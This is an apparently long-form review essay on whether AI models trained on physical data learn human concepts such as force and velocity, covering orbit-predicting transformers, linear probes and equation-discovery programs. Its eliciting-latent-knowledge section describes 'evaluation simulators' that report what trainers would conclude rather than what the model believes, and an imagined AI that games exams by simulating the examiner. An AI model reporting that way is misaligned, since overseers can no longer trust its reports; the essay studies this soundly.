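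The sensitivities depend on choices people make. Measuring a parameter in different units, or using its logarithm, changes how stiff it appears, and new instruments can make a sloppy combination stiff. The limiting model at the edge doesn't depend on the units, but whether it is accurate enough depends on the measurements. Some of our limiting theories might therefore be too inaccurate to be useful to a machine with much better instruments, although it could still derive them.

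Sloppiness also partly weakens the case for containment. If most microscopic details make no difference to the data, models with very different details can all fit, so a good fit doesn't guarantee the model that physicists prefer. Neural networks are an extreme example. Vafa and colleagues' network has so many weights that they could be changed in many ways with almost no effect on its predicted orbits. Newton could succeed with so few quantities because a simple theory exists at the edge, but training does not necessarily move a network towards that edge.

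## The case that a better theory could leave human concepts out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named Egan's Law, wrote in 2022 that whatever goes on inside the language model GPT-3 is very likely "incredibly alien". His claim is compatible with the law, which concerns what a model predicts, because he was describing how a model arrives at its predictions.

### The same outputs from different quantities

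A theory that replaces Newton's has to match his successful predictions, but not the steps in his calculations. Quine made this point about theories in general. In physics, for example, one can do Newtonian mechanics without mentioning force.

Suppose someone throws a ball straight up and it lands two seconds later. In Newton's method, gravity accelerates the ball downwards at $g$, or 9.8 metres per second per second. The ball must therefore have started at 9.8 metres per second and risen to 4.9 metres. The principle of least action gives the same answer by comparing whole paths. For each path that starts and ends on the ground two seconds apart, one takes the kinetic energy minus the potential energy at every instant and adds it all up. The ball follows the path with the smallest total. For a parabola that peaks at height $H$, the total per kilogram, in metres and seconds, is

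$$\tfrac{4}{3}\left(H^2 - gH\right)$$

This is smallest when $H = g/2$, which is again 4.9 metres.

A machine that used only this principle would predict every throw correctly without calculating a force. But the force would be easy to find, since it is the rate at which potential energy changes with height. Someone who thinks that accurate models must contain human physics can also cite natural latents. Any latent that fully explains the connection between a planet's earlier and later positions determines its velocity, whatever method produced the predictions. The argument from outputs therefore shows that a machine need not rely on Newton's quantities, but it doesn't show that the machine's internal state could leave them undetermined.

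Another reply is to require a theory to answer more questions. A list of past positions can match everything astronomers have seen, but it can't be used to predict where the planets would go if the Sun were twice as heavy. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that, in almost all environments of a certain kind, an agent that makes the best choice under every possible change must have learned how the variables affect one another. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) builds on this theorem. However, the theorem takes the list of variables as given. If the list includes masses and positions, the agent must learn how they are related. The theorem does not show that an agent looking at raw telescope images would divide the world into masses and positions.

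### Wigner's remark about neglected phenomena

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (1960), the physicist Eugene Wigner repeats a question from F. Werner, a Princeton student. Werner noted that physicists test their theories on a narrow selection of phenomena. He asked whether they could have built an equally successful theory that "has little in common with the present one" if they had focused on phenomena they now ignore and ignored some they now study. Wigner admitted that there was no definite evidence against this.

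Eugene Wigner compared physicists to a man with a bunch of keys who has to open several doors and always finds the right key on the first or second try. The man begins to doubt that each door has only one key. Similarly, mathematical ideas work very often in physics, for reasons nobody fully understands, so a theory's success doesn't show that no other theory would have worked.

Galileo's choice of phenomena illustrates the remark. Wigner thought Galileo's most important step was to study fairly heavy bodies, for which air resistance hardly matters. Someone who studied feathers might instead have treated a body's terminal speed $u$, the steady speed at which it ends up falling, as its most basic property. With a common formula for air resistance, the acceleration of a body falling at speed $v$ is

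$$g\left(1 - \frac{v^2}{u^2}\right)$$

But this physics of feathers contains Galileo's law as a limiting case. A stone with a terminal speed of 50 metres per second is moving at about 4.4 metres per second after falling one metre, and its acceleration is still within 1 per cent of $g$.

Werner's imagined theory could ignore some of the phenomena that ours explains. A machine that outdoes human physicists at their own work would have to explain those phenomena too, so the remark is weaker evidence against containment than it first appears. It is more relevant to a machine that studies other phenomena, since that machine might be very useful yet explain almost nothing about falling stones.

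Wigner also gave a reason to think that successful laws are more than convenient summaries. By his account, Newton could check the law of gravitation only to about 4 per cent, and it turned out to be accurate to better than one part in a million. A formula that only summarised Newton's data would probably not have been so accurate. But the least-action version of the theory is exactly as accurate, so this accuracy cannot show that force is the right quantity to use.

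### A machine with no need for approximations

Engineers use Newton's formulas because they are easier than Einstein's and accurate enough. A machine that could always run the full theory might never form the approximation. In special relativity, the approximation would save very little time, since a computer can calculate $\gamma$ in billionths of a second.

Even so, limited precision can bring Newton's formula back. Standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits. For a 70-kilogram person walking at 1.4 metres per second, $\beta^2$ is about $2 \times 10^{-17}$, so the computer rounds $\gamma$ to exactly 1. The relativistic formula $(\gamma - 1)mc^2$ then gives a kinetic energy of zero, when the right answer is about 69 joules. A programmer can fix this by rewriting the formula as

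$$K = \frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma + 1}\,mv^2$$

which is exactly equivalent but avoids subtracting two nearly equal numbers. When $\gamma$ is 1, the fraction is one half. A program that uses this formula at every speed has no separate Newtonian theory, but for slow bodies it calculates $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$.

In a discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (Wentworth, 2024), Wentworth imagines a more extreme case, an AI that models the whole world, including people, directly in terms of quantum fields. Its model contains human concepts in a sense, because the simulated people have them, but the AI does not use them in its own reasoning. To pass an exam, it could simulate how the examiner would react to each possible answer and choose the one that gets full marks. It could solve a pulley problem this way without using the idea of tension.

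Wentworth does not expect any strong AI to work like this. He thinks AIs will probably share most human concepts, and gave Yudkowsky's opposing view about a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being right. He thinks a lot depends on how long a faithful translation of a human concept would be in the AI's terms. If the translation were too long to fit in the system, the AI could not represent the concept at all.

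Many concepts in physics should have short translations. Given the atoms that make up a billiard ball, its velocity is their total momentum divided by their total mass. The sums have an enormous number of terms, but the rule takes one line. There is no comparably short rule for picking out a company or a promise from quantum fields.

Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, because electrons are part of the natural world it has to predict. He expected bigger differences in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand". Velocity seems to be the first kind of concept, like electrons. But whether an approximation such as Newtonian mechanics is good enough depends on how much accuracy the user needs and how much calculation the user can do. A machine might therefore have a quantity like velocity without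 treating Newtonian mechanics as a separate theory worth having.

### Limits on large machines

The quantum-field AI would need an impossible amount of computing power. In general, describing $n$ particles that each have two possible states takes $2^n$ numbers. For 300 particles this is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer would not have to store all these numbers, but it would need at least one unit of memory for each of the roughly $10^{25}$ atoms in an apple to simulate it atom by atom. Physicists have many shortcuts for such calculations, but most of them are approximations.

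Computing limits already affect how people use Einstein's theory of gravity. Even with powerful computers, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory predicts the positions of the planets using Newton's forces with small relativistic corrections, instead of solving Einstein's full equations. This takes far less computation and is accurate enough.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use Conway's Game of Life to show how limits affect what an observer learns. The game runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. The rules contain no concept of an object, but a five-cell pattern called a glider reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. A glider with a clear path therefore moves 100 cells diagonally in 400 steps, whereas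 applying the rules to every cell of a 200-by-200 grid for 400 steps would take 16 million updates.

An observer with unlimited computing power could predict Conway's Game of Life by running its rules. Finzi and colleagues point out that an observer with limited computing power would do better to learn about gliders, so its model could contain more structure than the rules that generated the data. By the same reasoning, a machine that knew the correct quantum theory would still benefit from learning about billiard balls.

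In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram argues that the same limits apply to any AI. Many systems are "computationally irreducible", which means that nobody can predict them in general without doing about as much work as running them step by step. Science succeeds where there are shortcuts around that work. Wolfram trained a network of about 800,000 weights on 32 million examples of a row of cells changing by a fixed rule. The network continued the simple patterns correctly but got the complicated ones only roughly right, and further training seemed unlikely to help much.

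This is a good answer to the claim that a powerful machine would need no approximations, but it does not show that the machine would use the ones physicists use. Wolfram thinks that irreducible systems contain infinitely many pockets where shortcuts work, and a machine might find pockets that physicists have not.

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky argued for expecting other minds to find the same concepts as humans. In *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (Minsky, 1985), he describes running the first few thousand of the simplest abstract computers, with help from a student, Daniel Bobrow. Most of them stopped, erased their input or got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all kept making a string of symbols longer by one, which is a primitive form of counting. Minsky concluded that any mind that tries simple ideas before complicated ones will discover arithmetic, because anything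 similar to it is much more complicated.

Minsky called his arguments "very weak" and conceded that they might apply only to early stages of a mind's development. They are even weaker for physics, because Newton's forces have a simple rival in the principle of least action, while arithmetic may have none. Training also doesn't try the simplest programs first, since it usually starts with a large network. Minsky's argument gives some reason to expect that a machine would find something equivalent to Newtonian mechanics, but little reason to expect one version over another.

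### Data that people have already filtered

The similarities between separately trained networks led Minyoung Huh and colleagues to propose the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. According to this hypothesis, networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared model of reality. If so, a machine's concepts should also resemble those of human scientists, who study the same reality.

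A more ordinary explanation is that the networks learn from the same people. Photographers take pictures of things that interest them, using cameras that record the colours human eyes can see, and writers describe many of the same things. A network trained on pictures and a network trained on text could both develop a concept of a car because people photograph cars and write about them. The networks' designs also give them similar inductive biases, such as a bias toward simple, smooth rules.

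Scientific data is filtered too. Physicists built the Large Hadron Collider partly because the Standard Model predicted the Higgs boson, and they used the same theory to decide which energies to explore and how to interpret the debris from collisions. Combining data from many fields would broaden a network's knowledge, but all the data would still come from instruments people designed to measure what they considered important. On this view, a network trained only on protein shapes or the distribution of galaxies might settle on concepts with no counterpart in everyday life.

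This argument seems right about pictures and text, and it makes them much weaker evidence about physics. But it removes a reason to expect human concepts in a machine's theory without giving a reason to expect different ones.

Filtering also has limits, because data can contradict the theory that people used to collect it, as measurements of Mercury's orbit contradicted Newton's theory of gravity. Different instruments can also lead to the same quantities. A telescope measures a planet's direction, while radar measures how long a signal takes to bounce back and how much the planet's motion shifts its frequency, but astronomers can calculate the same orbit from either.

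One could test this part of the argument by training one network on directions and another on radar echoes, then checking whether similar quantities appear in both. Simulated solar systems are a poor test of what a machine would learn from nature, because programmers use Newton's equations to generate the positions. If a network trained on them contained Newton's law, the simulated data would be an obvious explanation. If it didn't, that would show that even data generated entirely from a human theory doesn't ensure that a network learns that theory.

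### Knowledge that people cannot get out

The remaining argument is that even if human physics is somewhere in the machine, it is doubtful that people could find it. The obvious approach is to ask the machine. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of training a capable AI to report what it believes, even about things its trainers cannot observe, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. Friedl and colleagues call such an AI honest, which is different from truthful because its beliefs may be false. A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report, for example, is honest but wrong.

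Suppose astronomers train a model to infer unseen planets from disturbances in the orbits of visible ones, and grade its answers using Newton's theory. In all the training cases, such as Neptune, their grades are correct. A model that reports what it has inferred would then get a perfect score, but so would one that reports whatever the astronomers would conclude, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator.

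The two would disagree about Mercury. In 1859 Le Verrier attributed the unexpected turning of its orbit to an unseen planet, later named Vulcan, which does not exist. An evaluation simulator that had learned general relativity could still report Vulcan, because Newtonian astronomers would have marked that answer correct.

Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about this problem:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, then every model that does as well as possible under all the conditions considered is an evaluation simulator.
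- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, then training *may* produce an evaluation simulator, as long as the training method is indifferent between all models that do as well as possible in training.

The second theorem matters more here because the astronomers' marks were perfect, but it depends heavily on the assumption of indifference. Real training methods have inductive biases, which might favour honest models or evaluation simulators, and the theorem does not establish how likely either is. It also covers only feedback on a model's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead give feedback based on the model's internal workings, but leave open whether this would succeed.

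They also assume that the model and its trainers describe the world with the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. Since this assumption builds in human quantities, the theorems can't show that a better theory would lack them. They also leave open what would count as an honest answer to a question that refers to nothing in the machine's model. They do show that a model's answers can be poor evidence of what it believes. For example, a model might describe the force on a planet only because a physicist would expect it to.

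This problem is less serious for old theories than for new ones. Physicists can already calculate a planet's velocity and the force on it wherever Newton's theory is well confirmed, so they can check the machine's reports there. They have much more trouble checking its reports about cases that only the machine can predict.

Looking inside the network may also fail to reveal human concepts. Finzi and colleagues discuss pseudorandom generators, short programs whose output looks random to any observer who has realistic computing power but lacks the key. A network could in principle store a planet's velocity in a similarly scrambled form, where no linear probe would find it. The natural latent theorem allows for this.

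Researchers could get around this if the machine can predict positions at closely spaced times. For a planet at the Earth's distance from the Sun, they could request three positions an hour apart. The difference between the first two gives the planet's velocity, about 30 kilometres per second. The third is about 77 kilometres from where motion in a straight line at constant speed would have put it, which gives the acceleration. Repeating this at other distances from the Sun would show that the acceleration falls with the square of the distance. Researchers could therefore recover Newton's law from any sufficiently accurate machine, however scrambled its internal workings were, but they would not learn whether the machine had used the law.

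### Where the two sides disagree

Some of the disagreement is about which of the five strengths of "contain" matters. The quantum-field AI would match Newton's predictions, and its internal state would determine the velocity of every billiard ball, but it would not rely on that velocity. Wentworth and Yudkowsky could agree about all of this and still disagree about whether human physics was "in" the machine. The weakest strength is enough for someone asking whether Newton's predictions will survive, but following the machine's reasoning requires that the machine rely on human concepts, and the general arguments for containment do not establish that it would.

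The two sides also disagree about whether training favours human variables. Limits on computing encourage compact descriptions, and Newton's is very compact. But large networks have room for wasteful descriptions, and more than one compact description can fit the same motions. Researchers can study this with networks that learn from positions alone and with programs that choose their own variables.

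The last disagreement is about whether people could find the translation between the machine's quantities and ours. A short rule that gives velocity in terms of the machine's quantities would support those who expect to find human physics in a machine. A failed search is harder to interpret, because velocity might be missing or might be stored in a form that nobody tried. Allowing more complicated rules makes success more likely but less informative, since a complicated rule may construct velocity from quantities that don't already represent it.

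## What networks trained on planetary orbits learn

Kepler found patterns that predict where the planets will be, and Newton later found laws that explain those patterns and also cover tides and falling stones. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on planetary orbits to see whether it would learn Newton's laws as well as Kepler's patterns. It forecast orbits almost perfectly, but they found no sign that it used Newton's mechanics. Other groups have since disputed the reason for this result, and one disputes whether the network had failed to learn the mechanics.

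### Accurate positions and wrong forces

The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, which reads and writes sequences of separate symbols called tokens. Each of the ten million simulated systems had a star and up to ten planets, with positions recorded every week or every six months, for a total of 20 billion tokens. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and the network had to predict which bins the next position would fall in.

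The model's predictions for new systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. For predictions one step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is. The simulation left out the planets' gravitational pull on one another, so every planet followed an exact ellipse around its star.

Vafa and colleagues also tested the network on forces. They fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points. It predicted the force at the other points poorly. They also fine-tuned it to predict only the strength of the force, using thousands of simulated systems, and ran symbolic regression on its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, but symbolic regression produced a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of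 systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't involve distance.

For comparison, a simple lookup method used the true masses, positions and velocities to find the two most similar recorded cases, and estimated each force from them. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from those estimates all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned piecemeal rules instead of one law. I would not take the five formulas as five laws, because symbolic regression returns a formula for any set of numbers, and when the predictions are poor, the formula may mostly reflect the errors in the sample. But the lookup method shows that the procedure works when the predictions are good, so the network's predictions can't have been close to Newton's law. A second network, trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, also failed, leading to a force proportional to $m_1/e^r$,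 so the problem wasn't that stars are so much heavier than planets.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, and the network might have had trouble with it in particular. The inductive bias probe is a more general test of whether a network builds new rules out of Newton's quantities. For a planet and its star in a plane, six numbers make up the Newtonian state: the two masses, and two numbers each for relative position and relative velocity. The probe then works as follows:

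1. Make up a quantity that depends only on the state, such as twice the planet's mass minus its sideways speed.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 examples of that quantity.
3. Use the copy to predict the quantity for a fixed set of new cases.
4. Repeat with 100 made-up quantities, starting from the original network each time.
5. For every pair of new cases, $x_i$ and $x_j$, calculate how far apart the copies' predictions are on average:

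$$d(x_i, x_j) = \text{average over the 100 copies of } \big(\hat{m}(x_i) - \hat{m}(x_j)\big)^2$$

6. Compare these distances with those from a simple model that receives the state directly.

Many rules fit the same hundred examples, so the probe tests whether predictions depend on the state, not whether they are correct. Any rule based on the state gives the same answer for two cases in the same state. If the network extrapolates from the state, its copies should make similar predictions for such cases and usually different predictions for cases in different states. The orbit network's copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

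Networks trained on the board game Othello suggest a reason. They nearly always chose legal moves, but when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board, they often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one. Training on the next move had apparently taught them only what they needed to know about the board to choose legal moves. Predicting a planet's next position also takes less information than the full state contains.

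### Language models on the same problem

Vafa and colleagues gave a smaller test to three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting its sun, with the strength of the force at ten of them, but did not identify those numbers as forces. The masses are constant within one system, so a solver who tried an inverse-square rule could have found the rule's one unknown constant from a single example. Most of the models' predictions were poor. The models could certainly have stated Newton's law, so their difficulty was recognising that it applied.

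*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tests the newer models GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws. Their most common problem was failing to consider the right kind of law. In one world, the strength and sign of the interaction varied between particles, with hidden values of +1, +3 and −2, but all ten failed attempts assumed the same value for every particle. In a world with dark matter, Opus 4.7 measured a 6.7-fold excess in acceleration that the visible bodies could not explain, and attributed it to noise and chaos. The models made these errors because they stayed too close to familiar physics, whereas the orbit network started without any.

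### Looking back two steps or a hundred

Liu and colleagues traced the orbit network's failure partly to the bins. Each bin started training with its own random string of numbers, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were close together. In the trained network that Vafa's group had released, they found that a linear probe could recover the coordinates with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86, though they concede that the network might have stored the positions in some non-linear form. Without accurate positions, the network can't accurately calculate the distances it needs to calculate gravity.

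Finer bins make this harder. In a simpler task, predicting points on a wave, doubling the number of bins made the network need about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors accumulated until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this, and the predictions became more accurate than those from networks with bins.

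Even then, the networks did not become Newtonian until Liu and colleagues limited how far back they could look. In Newtonian mechanics, if the time step $\Delta t$ is short, a planet's next position is approximately

$$r_{\text{next}} \approx 2r_{\text{now}} - r_{\text{previous}} + a\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the bend due to its acceleration $a$. Every star in these simulations had the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position, and two positions are enough to predict the next one. A network with a context of two positions has to calculate the bend from them, while a network with a context of 100 can instead fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it.

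Liu and colleagues probed for both descriptions. For the ellipse, they looked for the lengths of its two axes and a vector along the long axis.

| | Context of 2 | Context of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Force, $R^2$ | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Ellipse parameters, $R^2$ | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Prediction error | Higher | Lower |

At an $R^2$ of 0.9, the typical error is about a third of the quantity's spread, and at 0.999 it is about 3 per cent. Each network therefore contained a rough version of the other's description. As the context grew, the networks gradually became more Keplerian and less Newtonian.

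The long-context network predicted better because it was less sensitive to noise. When velocity is estimated from two positions, an error in either one distorts the estimate and every later step. The same error barely changes an ellipse fitted to 100 positions.

So the more accurate model was the more Keplerian and less Newtonian one. This counts against the idea that better prediction alone leads a network to deeper laws. But it is poor evidence that networks learn concepts alien to human physics, since astronomers have used ellipses to describe orbits since 1609. If the star's mass is known, the ellipse and the planet's place on it also determine the position and velocity that Newton's theory uses.

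Kepler's description was enough here because every simulated orbit was an ellipse. If a passing star briefly pushed the planet, the two-step network could predict as before once both of its positions came from after the push, while the long-context network would be fitting one ellipse to positions from two different ones. Liu and colleagues expect Newtonian networks to do better in unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test this.

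They also chose a context of two because they knew the form of Newton's law. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes a similar point about a model of Mars's motion that uses Kepler's geometry and has some of his assumptions built in. The hint in Liu's experiment was milder, since it was only that the recent past is enough. Still, the experiment is better evidence that people who know Newton's mechanics can steer a network towards them than that a network would find them unaided.

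### Whether fine-tuning erased the physics

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that Vafa's method destroyed the physics it was meant to detect. Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so the network being tested is no longer the one that learned the orbits. They repeated the orbit experiment without changing the weights, fitting a linear probe to the network's internal numbers instead. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's force predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true forces. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05.

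A probe on the raw positions scored only 0.45, so the network itself did much of the conversion from positions to forces. Internò and colleagues also found that fine-tuning weakened the network's encoding of speed and of distance from the star, but not of mass. They attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass and most forces were of similar strength, so crude shortcuts worked.

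Their claim to have recovered the inverse-square law is less convincing. The best formula from their probe contained a $1/r^2$ term plus a leftover expression made of sines. A simpler candidate was $1/(1/r + 1.16)$, in which gravity grows stronger with distance. The probe also did badly on Venus, with a correlation of about 0.4, and its forces for Uranus were off by about 70 per cent. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an $R^2$ of at most 0.83, well below the two-step network's 0.999.

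The two groups' results are compatible because they measured different things. It can be possible to read force roughly from a network that does not use it when learning something new. Of the five strengths of "contain", Internò and colleagues tested read-out and found it fairly easy, while Vafa and colleagues tested reliance and found little of it.

Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more in its original training than it did. When Internò and colleagues tried several networks on a simulated supernova, none predicted the explosion well, and probes found almost no trace of its energy in the networks. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation with the energy to 0.71, presumably by teaching the network something new.

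Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), though, found in *Where Structure Enters a World Model* that a network's original training affects the result of fine-tuning, which would not happen if fine-tuning simply wiped out whatever the network had learned. They trained several versions of an orbit network almost the same size as Vafa's, then fine-tuned each on 25 force examples per orbit. They scored the direction of the predicted forces from 1 (exactly right) to −1 (backwards). The plain version averaged 0.34. A version that worked with positions relative to the star, and had also learned to predict how its internal numbers change over time, averaged 0.54. That is an improvement but still far from Newton's law, and each version was trained only once.

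Christou and colleagues also trained a network to report each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Over five runs, this reduced the average squared error of long forecasts from 0.86 to 0.14, in units of the Earth–Sun distance squared. Training on a quantity that isn't conserved instead gave an average error of 2.0, though the angular-momentum version did better in only three of the five runs. In their main comparison, angular momentum drifted more in the most accurate network's forecasts than in those of a less accurate one, so the best forecaster was not the most faithful to the physics, as in Liu's experiment.

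### What a linear probe can show

A probe can also detect information that a network did not learn in training, because even an untrained network preserves some of the information in its input. Bao (2026), in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, studied networks that learned from videos of a swinging pendulum. Even in untrained networks with random weights, Bao found formulas whose values had a correlation of up to 0.908 with the pendulum's energy. These formulas were more flexible than a linear probe, but the result shows why a probe's score should be compared with its score on an untrained network. Internò's comparison with raw positions partly addresses this concern.

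A model can also have a perfect probe score and still make wrong predictions. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) took a model of a pole balanced on a cart and added errors to its rule for predicting the next state. The probe's $R^2$ stayed at 1, because the current state was still perfectly readable. When they then scrambled the state in a reversible, non-linear way, linear probes did badly even when the model's prediction rule was exact, although a non-linear probe could still read everything.

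The equation for the next position raises a further doubt about Liu's result. Rearranged, it makes the acceleration proportional to

$$r_{\text{next}} - 2r_{\text{now}} + r_{\text{previous}}$$

which is a weighted sum of three positions. If a network's internal numbers include its two inputs and its prediction, a linear probe can assemble the horizontal and vertical parts of the force from them, even if the network never used a force. The strength of the force isn't a weighted sum of this kind, and Liu and colleagues could read that off too, so their result doesn't depend entirely on this shortcut.

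*JEPA-Anything* (2026) reports that the frequencies inside a network trained on simulated orbits follow Kepler's third law, by which a planet's orbital frequency is proportional to $a^{-3/2}$, where $a$ is half the length of its elliptical orbit. The fitted exponent was −1.4991. This result needs similar caution, because any model that forecasts orbits accurately over many years has to repeat them at the right rate, so its frequencies would probably follow the law however it worked.

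The most serious limit on using linear probes to find a better theory is that researchers must already have a quantity to look for. Liu and colleagues could look for forces and ellipses because physicists already had those concepts, and they acknowledge that the method doesn't produce equations by itself. If a network used a quantity that no physicist had thought of, every probe they tried could fail, or a probe for a related quantity could partly succeed and mislead them about what the network was doing. Vafa's probe has the same limitation because it needs a proposed state for comparison.

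Bao found a partial way round this. Instead of looking for energy, Bao searched for any quantity $C$ that stays nearly constant during each swing but differs between swings, by minimising

$$\frac{\text{average variance of } C \text{ within a swing}}{\text{total variance of } C}$$

The search used no measurements of angle, speed or energy. In three trained networks, it found a quantity that correlated with energy at about 0.97. It found nothing comparable in networks trained on a pendulum with friction, where energy isn't conserved. The researcher still has to suspect that something is conserved, but doesn't have to know what it is.

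Bao also tested whether the networks' predictions depend on this quantity. When a network predicted many frames ahead without new video, the quantity slowly drifted. Pushing it back towards its starting value at each step reduced the prediction error by about 3 per cent in all three networks, while holding random quantities constant usually increased the error, typically by about half. But in one network, 3 of the 20 random quantities worked better than the energy-like one. Unlike a probe score alone, these results are evidence that the networks rely on the quantity, though the evidence is modest and comes from one simple system.

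### From one simulated law to real science

Vafa said in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go" before such models handle more realistic problems. The orbit experiments show that excellent predictions don't guarantee that a network has found the underlying law, but it is less clear that a network trained on real and varied data would fail in the same way.

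Newton's theory is valuable largely because the same law covers moons, comets, tides and cannonballs. A network that only has to predict undisturbed ellipses gains nothing from that breadth. Even the real solar system would be harder to predict than the simulation, because the planets pull on each other. Jupiter shifts Saturn by up to about 0.8 degrees, or about nine of Vafa's bins, over a cycle of roughly 900 years, and no fixed ellipse can account for that. A simulation that included these pulls, with some falling bodies and tides in the training data, would be a fairer test of whether a network trained to predict motion learns about forces.

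Real data can also make forces harder to find. In the simulated systems, the masses and positions determine the force completely, but two real doors can swing in nearly the same way and need different forces because one has more friction. *Can Visual World Models See Force?* (2026) probed 13 models using videos of real interactions, such as opening a cabinet, paired with measurements of the force applied. In the cabinet example, two models responded to the moment of contact, but neither recovered how much force was applied. Some of the 13 models tracked force better than others. Size did not explain the differences, as world models with up to 14 billion weights did worse than a video model with one billion. Some of the missing information may not have been in the videos, in which case more training on them could not supply it.

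## Programs that write their own laws or choose their own variables

The probes in the orbit experiments could find only quantities that a physicist had already thought of. Another way to study machine concepts is to build a program that must choose its own quantities, either by writing definitions or by compressing its observations into a few numbers. If such a program arrived at mass and energy from raw data, that would be evidence that the data favour those concepts. The evidence would be much weaker if the programmers had unknowingly built the concepts in, as seems to have happened in a famous early case.

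### A law inside the scoring rule

In 2009, Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson described a program that searched for formulas by scoring candidates against the recorded motions of pendulums and similar devices, then combining and altering the best ones. They wrote that it had discovered Hamiltonians and Lagrangians "without any prior knowledge about physics". For simple systems, the Hamiltonian is the total energy, and the Lagrangian is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, the quantity summed along a path in the principle of least action.

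Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"*, examined the scoring rule. For two measured quantities $x$ and $y$, the program compares the observed ratio of their changes, $dx/dy$, with a ratio that it calculates from the candidate formula $f$. In the published rule for systems with more than two variables, the calculated ratio is

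$$\frac{\dfrac{\partial f}{\partial y} + \dfrac{\partial f}{\partial x}\dfrac{dx}{dy}}{\dfrac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \dfrac{\partial f}{\partial y}\dfrac{dy}{dx}}$$

Factoring $dx/dy$ out of the numerator leaves the denominator. The expression therefore equals $dx/dy$ for any $f$, so a wrong formula scores as well as a right one.

Since the program did find sensible laws, Hillar and Sommer suspected that it had used a different rule, and they tried to reconstruct it. For a body with position $x$, velocity $v$ and acceleration $a$, their version rewards formulas that satisfy

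$$v\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \pm a\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial v} = 0$$

The energy $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 + V(x)$ passes with the plus sign if $ma = -dV/dx$, which is Newton's second law. The Lagrangian $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 - V(x)$ passes with the minus sign under the same condition. Hillar and Sommer conclude that the rule contained the physics that the program seemed to discover. The minus sign works only when the kinetic energy has this simple form, which may be why the program found a double pendulum's Hamiltonian but not its Lagrangian.

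The criticism is a little too strong for the condition with the plus sign. For a single moving body, that condition means only that $f$ stays constant over time, so the programmers assumed that something is conserved, but not that it is energy. With the minus sign, the condition doesn't mean that anything stays constant, and the Lagrangian satisfies it only because of Newton's law.

*Science*, which had published the original paper, rejected Hillar and Sommer's comment. The original claim still appears in the literature, for example in the review *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023).

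Their approach also works for other claims of this kind. It involves listing the measurements, formula building blocks and scoring rule that the programmers supplied, then working out how much of the law these already imply.

### AI-Newton

A program from Peking University writes out definitions of its concepts. In *AI-Newton*, Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested it on 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and inclined planes. The experiments ranged from a single moving ball to four balls joined by four springs, and some involved bodies attracting each other in space. The program receives noisy positions, times and spring lengths, along with the geometry of each set-up, but no masses, forces or energies.

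It works in repeated trials, which go roughly as follows:

1. Pick an experiment and a few concepts, favouring choices that have paid off recently or that it has rarely tried.
2. Search for a combination of those concepts that stays constant or always equals zero.
3. If a law from other experiments fails in this one, try to repair it by adding a simple term.
4. Discard any law that follows from simpler ones.
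5. Turn useful expressions, such as conserved quantities, into new concepts with their own symbols.

The program defines velocity early on, as the rate of change of position. To define mass, it hangs a ball from a fixed spring and records how far the spring stretches. It then uses that number as the ball's mass in every other experiment.

Energy takes longer. The program finds that total kinetic energy stays the same when balls collide elastically, but not when a spring is involved. Adding a term for the energy stored in the spring restores the law. Further terms cover gravity near the ground and gravity between celestial bodies. Newton's second law grows in a similar way from acceleration, and for a ball on a spring near the ground it reads

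$$ma_x + \frac{\partial V_k}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial V_g}{\partial x} = 0$$

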